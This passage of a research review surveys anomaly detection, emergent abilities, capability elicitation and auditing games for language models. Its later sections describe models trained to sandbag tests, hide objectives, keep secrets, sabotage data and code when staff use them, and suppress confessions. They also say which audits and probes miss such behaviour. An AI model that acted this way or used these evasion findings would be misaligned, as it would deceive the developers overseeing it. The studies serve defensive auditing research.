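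More accurate classifiers aren't reliably better at detecting anomalies either. Zhang and colleagues found that transformers, a newer type of network, classified ImageNet more accurately than ResNet-50 but didn't detect anomalies noticeably better. *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Xiong, Xu and Yao, 2025) reports that newer versions of the models in a popular software library were more accurate but significantly worse at detection. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50 and found that as accuracy rose, detection first improved and then declined.

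Some of the disagreement between results comes from faulty test sets. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) traced an AUROC of 33% to a supposed anomaly class that was in the training data, so the detector had correctly treated it as familiar. After Balachandran retrained the models without that class, the AUROC rose to 91%. A check for this mistake in 24 standard pairs of datasets flagged one pair, which Balachandran attributes to the pair being hard, so the mistake doesn't seem to explain the low scores on near anomalies.

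### Do the detectors answer the wrong question?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) argues that better scores and cleaner datasets will not fix out-of-distribution detection. An operator wants to know whether an input comes from a different distribution from the training data. Logit-based methods instead measure whether the classifier is unsure which familiar label to choose, and feature-based methods measure whether the input's features are far from those seen in training. These measurements often give the right answer, but nothing in a classifier's training ensures that they do.

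Li and colleagues illustrated the problem with features in a small experiment, training a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks and then showing it dogs. The network hadn't learned the features that distinguish cats from dogs, because telling cats from trucks didn't require them. Its features for dogs overlapped with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 54%, close to chance.

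In one study, researchers trained a linear classifier on the features that larger ImageNet models produced for both ordinary images and anomalies. They call this classifier an oracle because an operator would already need the anomalies to train it, and they treat its remaining errors as irreducible. On a difficult set, these errors came to more than 5% even for the largest model tested. That estimate may be too pessimistic, because a more flexible classifier, or one that also used earlier layers, might do better than a linear classifier on the last layer.

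Li and colleagues closed much of the gap between ordinary detectors and the oracle by keeping only the feature directions that best separated the anomalies from familiar images. Across four models, this improved detection with the Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points on average. But the best directions for one set of anomalies made detection worse on others, so a designer who doesn't know the anomalies in advance cannot tell which directions to keep.

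Logit-based scores can mistake normal inputs for anomalies. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, like the cat, dog and horse in the earlier example, and a classifier is rightly unsure about them. When Li and colleagues used logit-based scores to separate such photographs from real anomalies, the AUROC was only about 60%. The scores can also miss anomalies, especially when a model is confident on unfamiliar text. One model classified the relation between two sentences with 96% accuracy, but it was so confident on two unfamiliar datasets that logit-based scores missed more than 90% of their examples.

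Another approach is to model the training data directly and flag inputs that have a low probability under the model. Li and colleagues use a one-dimensional example to show why this can fail. Suppose familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0, and anomalies follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data ranks inputs by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of about 86%. Ranking them by value, with larger numbers treated as more suspicious, gives 92%. The second ranking is better because it uses the fact that anomalies tend to be larger.

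They are also sceptical of outlier exposure, which trains a classifier on example outliers. In one test, a network learned to tell keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the example outliers. It recognised bottles and cans as anomalies but struggled with hamsters and mice. In another test, outlier exposure reduced accuracy on altered images of familiar classes by more than 10%.

Li and colleagues also published the argument as a position paper at ICML, a large machine-learning conference. Balachandran's response, the most direct so far, supports it. Across 19 settings with clean data, a classifier trained on labelled anomalies reached AUROCs of 87–100%, and no detector without labels matched it. The experiment with lists of names also supports the argument.

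The best counterargument is that a detector with a benchmark AUROC of 96% on far anomalies is useful even if, strictly, it measures something else. Li and colleagues also accept that training on more varied data generally improves detection. Their argument seems right for near anomalies, and against any claim that a detector will work on anomalies nobody has described. It is a less persuasive reason to give up on detecting obviously foreign inputs.

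### False alarms

The false alarms discussed in the roadmap are a bigger problem here than in the earlier example of trojaned networks, because anomalies can be far rarer than one input in a hundred. Suppose a system receives a million inputs, of which 100 are anomalies, and a detector catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of ordinary inputs. The detector raises 95 true alarms and 0.05 × 999,900 ≈ 50,000 false ones, so an operator would have to check more than 500 alarms, on average, to find each anomaly.

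That detector is better than almost every detector in the benchmarks. If its scores for ordinary and anomalous inputs follow bell curves of equal width, its AUROC is 99%. The best AUROC in OpenOOD v1.5 on near anomalies in ImageNet-1K is 82%. Under the same assumption, a detector with that AUROC has to flag about 63% of ordinary inputs to catch 95% of anomalies.

Measured error rates on far anomalies are also high. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) reports results for nine older scoring methods on ResNet-50, and their average AUROCs match OpenOOD's. If the error rates also follow OpenOOD's definition, these methods wrongly flagged between 34% and 83% of ordinary images when they caught 95% of the anomalies.

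Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more anomalies. For the detector with an AUROC of 99%, a threshold that flags one ordinary input in 10,000 leaves about 100 false alarms but catches only about 33 of the 100 anomalies. *A Online Statistical Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, by Ma, Zou and Liu, proposes a rule for setting thresholds that controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. This rate is closer than AUROC to what an operator cares about. With a weak score, though, such a rule can control the rate only by raising very few alarms.

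### Ordinary outputs for unusual reasons

An input can also look ordinary and still make a model work in an unusual way, as a subtle trojan trigger does. Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to catch such inputs, in the same spirit as ARC's mechanistic defences against trojans. Paul Christiano of ARC set out the idea in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.)

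Suppose an AI system guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. The camera may show the diamond because it is still there, or because a thief has put a picture of it in front of the lens. The predicted image is the same in both cases, so checking it doesn't help. Christiano proposes finding an explanation of why the model predicts a safe-looking image in cases where people are confident that the diamond was safe. The detector then checks whether the same explanation accounts for a new prediction. If it doesn't, the prediction is a mechanistic anomaly, and people should investigate before relying on it.

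Nobody can yet produce such explanations for a large network, so experiments have relied on simpler signals, such as statistics of its activations. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built a test for the camera problem in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023). It consists of four text datasets in which several measurements indicate whether some event happened. In some examples all the measurements are positive because the event happened, and in others because something tampered with them. The detector has to tell these apart. Several techniques beat simple baselines on most of the datasets, but none reached the best achievable performance.

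EleutherAI, a research group known for its open language models, tried a wider range of detectors in 2025. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose used models trained to answer correctly when the prompt contains one name, such as Alice, and to make systematic errors when it contains another, such as Bob. They fitted detectors to the models' internal activity under normal conditions and tested whether the detectors flagged the other cases. Some detectors worked very well on particular tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. They thought the approach might already be useful where mistakes do little harm, but that high-stakes uses would need better detectors and better evaluation.

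This resembles the result for images. A detector fitted only to normal behaviour has to separate the differences that matter from those that don't, and activations vary between prompts for many harmless reasons. The kind of explanation ARC wants would solve this problem by identifying the relevant differences, but experiments so far have tested only substitutes for it.

### What providers use against misuse

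Companies that run language models have published systems for detecting dangerous requests, which come from a very small share of users. These systems work differently from anomaly detectors, although the problem sounds similar. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes classifiers trained on examples that a language model generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. In tests on real traffic, an improved version raised the share of refused requests by 0.38 percentage points and required about 24% more compute.

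A successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), uses linear probes together with separate classifiers. A first stage that needs little computation screens all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a more computationally intensive second stage. The system used a fortieth of the computation of a single large classifier, with a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic. Google DeepMind also uses probes against misuse in Gemini, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which found that earlier designs often failed on conversations much longer than the training examples.

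Using two stages also reduces false alarms. Suppose the first stage flags 5% of harmless exchanges, and the second wrongly confirms 1% of those. In a million exchanges with 100 harmful ones, the second stage cuts false alarms from about 50,000 to 500. If each stage catches 95% of the harmful exchanges that reach it, the two together catch about 90 of the 100.

These systems appear to draw little on out-of-distribution scores. They look for content described in advance, so they should pass a harmless request even if it is strange and flag a dangerous one even if it is common. The most similar method in the anomaly literature is probably Li and colleagues' oracle, which also learned from labelled examples of what to flag and what to pass. Providers can build such a classifier because they know roughly which misuse they fear, but it may miss kinds of misuse that nobody thought to include, which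 anomaly detection was meant to catch.

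## Experiments on discovering unnoticed capabilities

A company can watch for misuse of a model's ability only if it knows the model has that ability. The roadmap's examples raise two separate problems. GPT-3 gained the ability to do arithmetic as it was made larger, so developers need to predict what larger models will be able to do. The Unreal Engine effect was discovered only after release, so developers also need a way to search existing models for unnoticed abilities.

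### Whether abilities appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) collects dozens of examples of abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have. It calls them emergent, meaning that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For example, on a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero below 13 billion parameters and much higher at that size. The scores of Google's LaMDA models rose sharply at 68 billion.

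Developers can misread why a model fails a test. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance on Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause and suggested trying a different one. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later beat chance without that change.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that most of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. They start from the observation that a model's loss per token tends to fall smoothly as the number of parameters N grows, for instance as (N/c)^α, where c is a positive constant and α a negative one. The probability of getting a single token right is then

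p = exp(−(N/c)^α)

If an answer has L tokens and counts only when all of them are right, the model's accuracy is about p^L. This treats errors on different tokens as independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is not true, but the results resemble the published curves. For answers of ten tokens it gives:

| Loss per token | Per-token accuracy | Wrong tokens per answer, on average | Share of answers entirely right |
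|---|---|---|---|
| 0.89 | 0.41 | 5.9 | 0.0001 |
| 0.45 | 0.64 | 3.6 | 0.01 |
| 0.22 | 0.80 | 2.0 | 0.11 |
| 0.11 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.35 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

The loss roughly halves at each step, so each step requires about the same proportional increase in parameters. The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, but the share of perfect answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. A small test makes the jump look even sharper, because with 100 questions the model in the top row would almost certainly score zero.

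Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models with two arithmetic tasks. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the jumps turned into smooth improvement. When they kept the strict score but used many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grading. Neither metric gives partial credit.

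Wei and colleagues anticipated part of this. They warned that exact-match scoring could disguise gradual improvement, and found that on six BIG-Bench tasks the loss improved in small models whose scores were still close to chance. But they thought this explanation was incomplete, partly because many emergent abilities involve multiple-choice questions, which don't require getting a long answer entirely right.

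The best evidence that some thresholds are real comes from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. On eight of their 12 datasets, scores improved steadily as the training loss fell. On the other four, which contained exam questions and mathematical word problems, models of every size scored no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2.

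Du and colleagues then re-scored the exam questions by the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. Even this continuous measure began to improve only past the threshold. The Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, started improving earlier, but it can improve without any gain in knowledge. On questions with four options, a model that always puts 100% on an arbitrary option has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that gives every option 25% scores 0.75 (lower is better), though neither can answer the questions. This is a reason for caution about one of Schaeffer and colleagues' results, in which jumps in the performance of LaMDA models disappeared under the Brier score. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) likewise stresses that a continuous metric means little until someone compares it with a relevant baseline.

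Later work mostly supports the view that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps in ability but not all. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists a few tasks, including translation between French and English, on which scores jumped even when answers could earn partial credit. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures during the training of small models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), another survey, reaches the same conclusion about metrics.

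Schaeffer and colleagues therefore seem right about many of the published jumps, and a developer who records partial credit will often get an earlier warning. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends further checks before anyone claims emergence, such as varying the prompts, removing worked examples from them, and looking for internal measures that change before the visible jump. But Wei and colleagues' practical concern remains, because the strict score is sometimes the one that matters. If a dangerous procedure works only when all ten steps are right, the chance of success follows the last column of the table. Forecasting is also still hard. Developers can predict the training loss of a larger model well, but *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) describes the evidence on specific abilities as less conclusive.

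### Tests for named hazards

Everyone in this dispute studied tasks that somebody had already chosen. BIG-Bench was perhaps the closest anyone came in the next year or so to the broad scan that the roadmap had proposed. Developers' safety policies were narrower. As Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) explain in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and others have safety plans under which they add safeguards if tests show that a model has certain dangerous capabilities. The US government's 2023 executive order on AI also named specific concerns, including nuclear, biological and chemical threats and threats to critical infrastructure.

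Limiting the tests to listed abilities makes sense, because a rule of this kind needs a named ability and a threshold, and an open-ended scan provides neither. But the tests miss any ability nobody thought to list. For example, tests about weapons and hacking would not show whether a model could identify the author of an anonymous text.

The tests can also miss an ability that is on the list if the prompts don't bring it out. Researchers have worked on both weaknesses by automating the search for new tasks and by deliberately hiding abilities in models to see whether anyone could recover them.

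### Automating the search

Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, used one language model, the "scientist", to write tests for another, the "subject". The scientist is given a sample of the tasks found so far and writes a new family of tasks as code, with instructions and a scoring rule. It discards any family that is too similar to an existing one. The subject then attempts the tasks several times. The program records a capability if the subject consistently succeeds and a failure if it consistently fails.

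In the main experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4o played both roles for 5,000 rounds. This produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 broad groups, at about ten cents per task. GPT-4o solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues but sometimes failed to carry out three arithmetic operations in a row. About 20% of the scientist's proposals were still new at the end, so the search had not exhausted the possible tasks.

Lu and colleagues asked human reviewers to check the results, and the reviewers judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. Their marking agreed fairly well with the automatic marking, with an F1 score of 0.86 (an average of the share of answers marked correct that were correct and the share of correct answers that were marked correct). Agreement was lower on tasks that the reviewers rated very difficult, and the automatic marker passed answers somewhat more readily than the reviewers did.

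One published example shows the difficulty. GPT-4o had to identify a solid from three views, and Lu and colleagues present the result as a surprising success at spatial reasoning. The task looks faulty, because on the natural reading the object is seven units tall in the front view and five in the side view. The answer also looks wrong. GPT-4o called the solid a square pyramid, although both views show a triangle on top of a four-sided shape, and gave its height as three units in one sentence and five in the next.

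Poor grading of hard tasks is a serious limitation, since the unnoticed abilities that matter most are those at the edge of what models can do. The scientist model also tests only the abilities it thinks to propose. Because the subject model is given only an ordinary prompt to reason step by step, the test would record a failure for any ability that needs special prompting or training.

*Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli, 2025) describes a later system that chooses its tests more carefully. It uses a language model to divide a subject area into many specific capabilities, estimates how well the model under test would do on each, and picks the next test based on which result would be most informative. This gives a fuller picture for the same effort, but someone still has to choose the subject area.

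### Recovering abilities that researchers hid

Elicitation means prompting or training a model to show the full extent of an ability. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. Asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but giving it a French–English dictionary is not, since the dictionary supplies much of the ability. The paper explains that a failed attempt to elicit a capability does little to show that it is absent, because nobody can try every reasonable prompt.

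Researchers built models whose hidden abilities they already knew. A password-locked model performs at its best only when the prompt contains a password, and otherwise performs like a much weaker model. The researchers then try to recover the ability without using the password. They use the model's score with the password to measure how much there was to recover. This extends the roadmap's idea from implanting known flaws to hiding known capabilities, with the password acting like a trojan's trigger.

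The main experiments used models with about seven billion parameters and four kinds of task: writing code, solving mathematical problems, explaining faults in code, and answering multiple-choice questions. When the answers were long, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model little to learn from. On explaining faults, models trained on reference answers never scored as high as they did with the password.

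Training on one part of a subject usually unlocked the rest, even when each part had its own password. Training worked much less well when the demonstrations came from a subject in which the researchers had hidden nothing. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model and were often wrong, performance stayed below the full level no matter how many were used. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the evidence from some real tests, such as those in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude to check for dangerous abilities.

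Sometimes nobody can supply a good demonstration, but people can recognise a good answer. Greenblatt and colleagues tried several forms of reinforcement learning for such cases. In one, the locked model attempted 640 problems, the researchers trained it on the best 64 answers, and they repeated this 50 times. This method recovered most of the ability on both coding tasks, but it did poorly on mathematics when the model started from a very low level, because there were often no correct answers to reinforce. A model that gets 10% of answers right produces about 64 correct ones per round, while one that gets 0.1% right produces none in about half the rounds.

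These figures may understate how hard it is to uncover abilities that nobody hid deliberately. The researchers had trained their models to use the hidden skill well, which may have made it easier to elicit than a natural one. In a toy experiment, very small models locked from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards.

Every model in the main experiments also had a hidden ability to recover. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) likewise tried to recover hidden abilities from password-locked models. Taylor and colleagues note that less earlier work had examined false positives, in which an investigator concludes that a model is hiding abilities when it is already performing as well as it can.

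### The sandbagging game

Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability on a test. To test whether anyone could detect it, Taylor and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, held an auditing game. In such a game, investigators try to find a planted flaw without being told what it is. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two were password-locked to score at least ten percentage points lower on at least one test, and three were benign. A blue team of similar size had to tell them apart.

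The sandbagging models, Cedar and Oak, were both versions of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Cedar underperformed on many tests and Oak only on hacking challenges. The benign models were Baobab, Maple and Yew. The tests covered general reasoning, programming, hacking, graduate-level science and tic-tac-toe. The blue team could compare each model with a small reference model that it knew to be benign, but not with the other models under investigation.

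The blue team first had 160 person-hours to study the models without training them, and then another 80 with training allowed. To win, it had to give each sandbagging model a probability of at least 90% and each benign model no more than 50%, and to support its accusations with clear evidence. Its overall probabilities that each model was sandbagging were:

| Model | Truth | Without training (%) | With training (%) |
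|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tests | 25 | 96 |
| Oak | Sandbags on hacking only | 93 | 49 |
| Baobab | Benign | 92 | 92 |
| Maple | Benign | 91 | 49 |
| Yew | Benign | 95 | 95 |

Without training, the blue team got one model out of five right. It accused all three benign models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Even its correct verdict on Oak was poorly supported, because it most strongly suspected Oak of holding back on a reasoning test where Oak was not doing so. With training, it got two out of five right. Five models are too few to show that the blue team did worse than chance, since somebody tossing a coin for each model would get no more than one right about 19% of the time. Taylor and colleagues also think that the rules encouraged the blue team to exaggerate its probabilities.

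### What went wrong without training

The blue team relied mainly on black-box methods. Its members read transcripts and used language models to look for suspicious mistakes. They found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts. Taylor and colleagues conclude that a red team can hide underperformance from this kind of inspection.

The same methods produced many false alarms. The red team had given some models harmless quirks, such as switching between languages, and these looked like signs of sabotage. An automated investigator flagged Baobab's score of 49.9% on the science test as suspicious because it was so close to half. Yew was the benign reference model with extra layers that did nothing, but the blue team expected it to outperform the reference model and grew suspicious when it didn't.

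Prompting was no better. The blue team tried worked examples and 16 different instructions, some of which, such as Bible verses, should not have helped a benign model. But benign models often improved as much as sandbagging ones, and Cedar improved less than Yew. Different models responded to different prompts, so the reference model was a poor guide to how much improvement was normal. Asking the models directly or trying to trick them into confessing did not work either.

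Linear probes did somewhat better. The blue team trained them on activations recorded while the models pretended to be honest or dishonest characters, then ran them during the tests. Cedar's probe scores were clearly elevated across many tests, and the blue team would have made better predictions if it had trusted the probes. But it had good reasons to doubt them, because some of the harmless quirks set them off, the probe for Oak did not work, and a poorly chosen baseline made Maple look deceptive.

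The blue team had done much better in an easier trial game. It had only 40 person-hours and used mostly black-box methods, but it caught one of two sandbagging models, was moderately suspicious of the other and accused none of the benign ones. The red team had made little effort to win that game and had given the benign models no quirks.

### What training recovered

When the rules allowed training, the blue team used the method that had worked for Greenblatt and colleagues. It repeatedly fine-tuned the suspect model on one transcript of a stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, solving a problem from the test. Cedar improved greatly on the tests where it had been sandbagging, and ended up scoring higher than it had with the password.

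The team missed Oak because it ran out of time before trying this training on the hacking challenges. Taylor and colleagues ran that training after the game, and Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points. The password raised the score by only 13 points, so the training showed that Oak could do better, but the gain was larger than the ability Oak had been hiding.

Benign models improved too, which made the method less useful for identifying which models were hiding capabilities. Baobab gained ten points on the science test, and so did the reference model on some reasoning tasks. In tic-tac-toe, most models rose to nearly 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by copying the demonstration. The blue team also kept whichever version of each model had improved most during training, which would tend to inflate the gains for all models.

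Other kinds of training were less effective. Training Cedar on one test usually raised its scores on others, but this did not work for a model like Oak that sandbagged on one kind of task. Training the models not to refuse requests did not recover any hidden capabilities. After the game, the researchers also tried sparse autoencoders and adding noise to the models' activations. Both showed some promise, but by then everyone knew which models were sandbagging.

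Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on the test tasks to remove any sandbagging, without first checking whether there is any. This is sensible for a safety decision, which depends on what a model can do rather than why it first scored badly. Demonstrations can teach a skill as well as reveal one, so developers would have to accept some overestimates. Password-locked models may also be unusually easy to unlock, so the training may work less well on a model that works out for itself when to hold back. However, a model that reasoned openly about its strategy might be easier to catch than Cedar, which was trained directly to underperform.

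### Abilities that nobody can demonstrate

Training on demonstrations works only if someone has identified the task and can perform it. The roadmap's proposal to predict capabilities from weights alone would avoid both requirements, but none of these experiments tried it. Du and colleagues predicted scores from training loss, which is measured by running the model on text, and probes need a model's activations on particular prompts. Weight analysis for trojans usually relied on labelled networks, so a version for capabilities would presumably need many similar models with known abilities. Cruder clues, such as parameter count, can mislead. Yew had more parameters than the reference model but exactly the same abilities.

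Demonstrations are also unavailable when a model can do something that no person has done. A recent case may be an example. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and had always been there. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards. Both companies had reported them to the US government, and both are moving their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned.

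The companies deliberately test cryptographic ability before releasing a model, so this success came from testing for a named hazard, not from an open-ended scan. They have not published their methods, and the statement omits how much of the work the models did and whether the results surprised anyone. But a benchmark with a fixed answer key could not have contained a weakness that nobody knew about, so somebody had to give the models an open problem and then recognise that the result was correct.

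## Auditing games with planted behaviours in language models

The blue team in the sandbagging game knew what kind of flaw it was looking for. In most auditing games the investigators don't.

Auditing games put into practice the roadmap's proposal to implant known flaws. Trojan contests did this too, but a trojan has a trigger and a target, so organisers can score an answer automatically. The flaw in an auditing game is usually a disposition, such as flattering users or favouring one country's interests. It may have no trigger, or may appear whenever a conversation turns to a certain subject. Auditors describe the flaw in words, and a person or another language model has to judge whether the description is correct. The usual score is the share of investigations that end in a correct description, and it depends partly on how many guesses the rules allow.

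### The hidden-objectives game

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) set the pattern for later auditing games. The researchers trained a model to write whatever it expected its reward model to score highly, and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three identified it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The teams used several techniques, including sparse autoencoders. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) recounts that teams recognised the objective from the features active inside the model.

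This was a much better result than the blue team's in the sandbagging game. But the game had only one model, which did have a hidden objective, so it couldn't show how often the same methods would wrongly flag a harmless model. Games with human players are also hard to repeat, because nobody can play again after learning the answer.

### Automated auditors

AI agents can repeat an auditing game as often as researchers like because they don't remember earlier runs. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described three such agents. An investigator agent used chat, data analysis and interpretability tools to look for a model's hidden flaw. A third-party summary of the post gives its success rate on the auditing game as 13%. An evaluation agent wrote tests of how often a model shows a behaviour a researcher has named, and 88% of its tests measured what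 they were supposed to. A red-teaming agent held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel and uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours. These figures can't be used to rank the agents because their tasks differed. Anthropic later released an open-source replication of the model from the hidden-objectives game, so outsiders can test their own auditors on it.

In January 2026, Anthropic ran a blind game to see whether its audits would catch a model trying to sabotage the company. It trained three saboteurs, which did things like deleting data and making damaging changes to code, generally only when Anthropic's staff were using them. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three and accused neither of two harmless models. This was a fairly easy test, since Anthropic had not trained the saboteurs to hide. Two harmless models are also too few to show much about how often the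 audit raises false alarms. An auditor who wrongly accused a third of harmless models would still clear both 44% of the time.

### Models that keep a secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, set a narrower puzzle, in which the auditor knows roughly what sort of secret a model has. They trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information while refusing to admit to it:

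- The "taboo" models give hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never say it. The word doesn't appear in their training data.
- The user-gender models give advice that suits a user of one particular gender, and deny knowing the user's gender.
- The side-constraint model follows an extra instruction that arrives in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as plain characters, and never reveals what the instruction was.

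A smaller language model played the auditor. It saw one conversation and the output of one tool, and then had to guess the secret.

The best tools were black-box. In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. In a variant, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own, since training a model to be discreet as an assistant may not affect what it writes as a user. Both methods succeeded more than 90% of the time on the user-gender and side-constraint models. Guessing the user's gender would succeed 50% of the time.

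Almost no method worked on the taboo models when the auditor asked for the word outright. Cywiński and colleagues think training had strongly suppressed the English word. Prefilling worked notably better when they asked for the word in another language.

White-box tools also improved on using the conversation alone, but by a smaller margin. A model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, in which case its activations may contain little trace of the secret. The tools did better on ordinary questions that the model had to use its secret to answer.

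### White-box tools

Cywiński and colleagues argue for examining a model's internals because a model has to represent a secret somewhere to act on it. Four tools recur in auditing games.

The **logit lens** is the simplest. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. After the last layer, it multiplies the activations by a matrix that has one row for every token in the vocabulary, which gives the logits for the next token. The logit lens takes this last step early, using the activations h from a middle layer:

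probabilities = softmax(W · norm(h))

W is the matrix that converts activations into logits, and norm rescales the activations as the model would. Suppose the vocabulary contains only "gold", "hint" and "river", and the rescaled activations are (2, 1). If the rows of W for these words are (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 1), the logits are 5, 3 and 1, and the probabilities are about 87%, 12% and 2%. The auditor sees "gold" ranked first even if later layers keep it out of the answer.

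**Sparse autoencoders** give the auditor a list of active features, often with a short description of each. The list can be long, and many of its features are active in almost any text. Cywiński and colleagues therefore ranked each feature f by

score(f) = (average activation of f on the chosen tokens) × ln(1 / d)

where d is the share of tokens in a large body of text on which f is active. Suppose a punctuation feature has an average activation of 4 and is active on one token in ten. It scores 4 × ln 10 ≈ 9.2. A feature for precious metals with an activation of only 2 scores 18.4 if it is active on one token in 10,000, so it ranks higher.

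**Steering vectors** change a model's activations instead of displaying them. The auditor runs the model on two contrasting texts, such as an honest answer and a dishonest one, and subtracts one set of activations from the other to get a vector v. As the model writes its answer, the tool adds α · v to the activations at every token, where α sets the strength. If α is too high, the model produces nonsense. The auditor then compares the steered answer with the normal one.

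**Activation oracles** are language models that answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, gave the oracle a prompt containing placeholder tokens and a question in plain English, such as what word the model is hiding. At each placeholder, they added an activation v from the suspect model to the oracle's own activation h:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

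The double bars stand for a vector's length. If h has length 10 and v has length 250, v shrinks to length 10 before the addition, so it can't swamp the oracle.

The oracles were trained on about a million examples. In some, they had to identify the instructions a model had received. In others, they had to answer yes-or-no questions about a text or predict the words just before or after the ones that the activations came from. None of the examples used activations from a model with a planted secret. The oracle still named the taboo word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box tool. On the encoded instructions, it scored 59%, compared with 52%. It matched or beat the best black-box method on two of the three kinds of secret, but prefilling scored much higher on the encoded instructions.

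An oracle's correct answer is hard to interpret. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) points out that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that. An auditor who has the transcript learns nothing new from such an answer. The taboo word is a better test because it appears nowhere in the text.

### AuditBench

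Until 2026, researchers had only a handful of models with planted flaws to compare these tools on. Sheshadri and colleagues then made 56 by training copies of Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, each with one of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours are obvious, such as flattering every user. Others appear only in certain contexts. For example, one model subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives nothing but praise to people who work at Anthropic.

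The researchers made four versions of each behaviour by combining two ways of planting it with two ways of suppressing confessions. They trained half of the models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained the other half on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour.

In a blog post about the benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues report that the models trained on documents at first confessed to their planted behaviours in response to about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on demonstrations in response to about 9%. The researchers then trained half of the models on conversations with the confessions removed. They trained the other half with a method called KTO, which also learns from examples of what not to do, in this case the original confessions. KTO cut the confession rates to about 2% for the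 models trained on documents and about 1% for those trained on demonstrations.

The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most configurations it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses, and another language model checked whether any of them was right. Each configuration was run 16 times on each model, which gave 896 attempts per configuration.

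| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| Text completion, prefilling or writing the user's message, with the agent's own prompts | 34.5–35.0 |
| Prefilling, with generated prompts | 51.6 |
| Writing the user's message, with generated prompts | 53.2 |
| Text completion, with generated prompts | 58.0 |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated red-teaming program | 30.9 |
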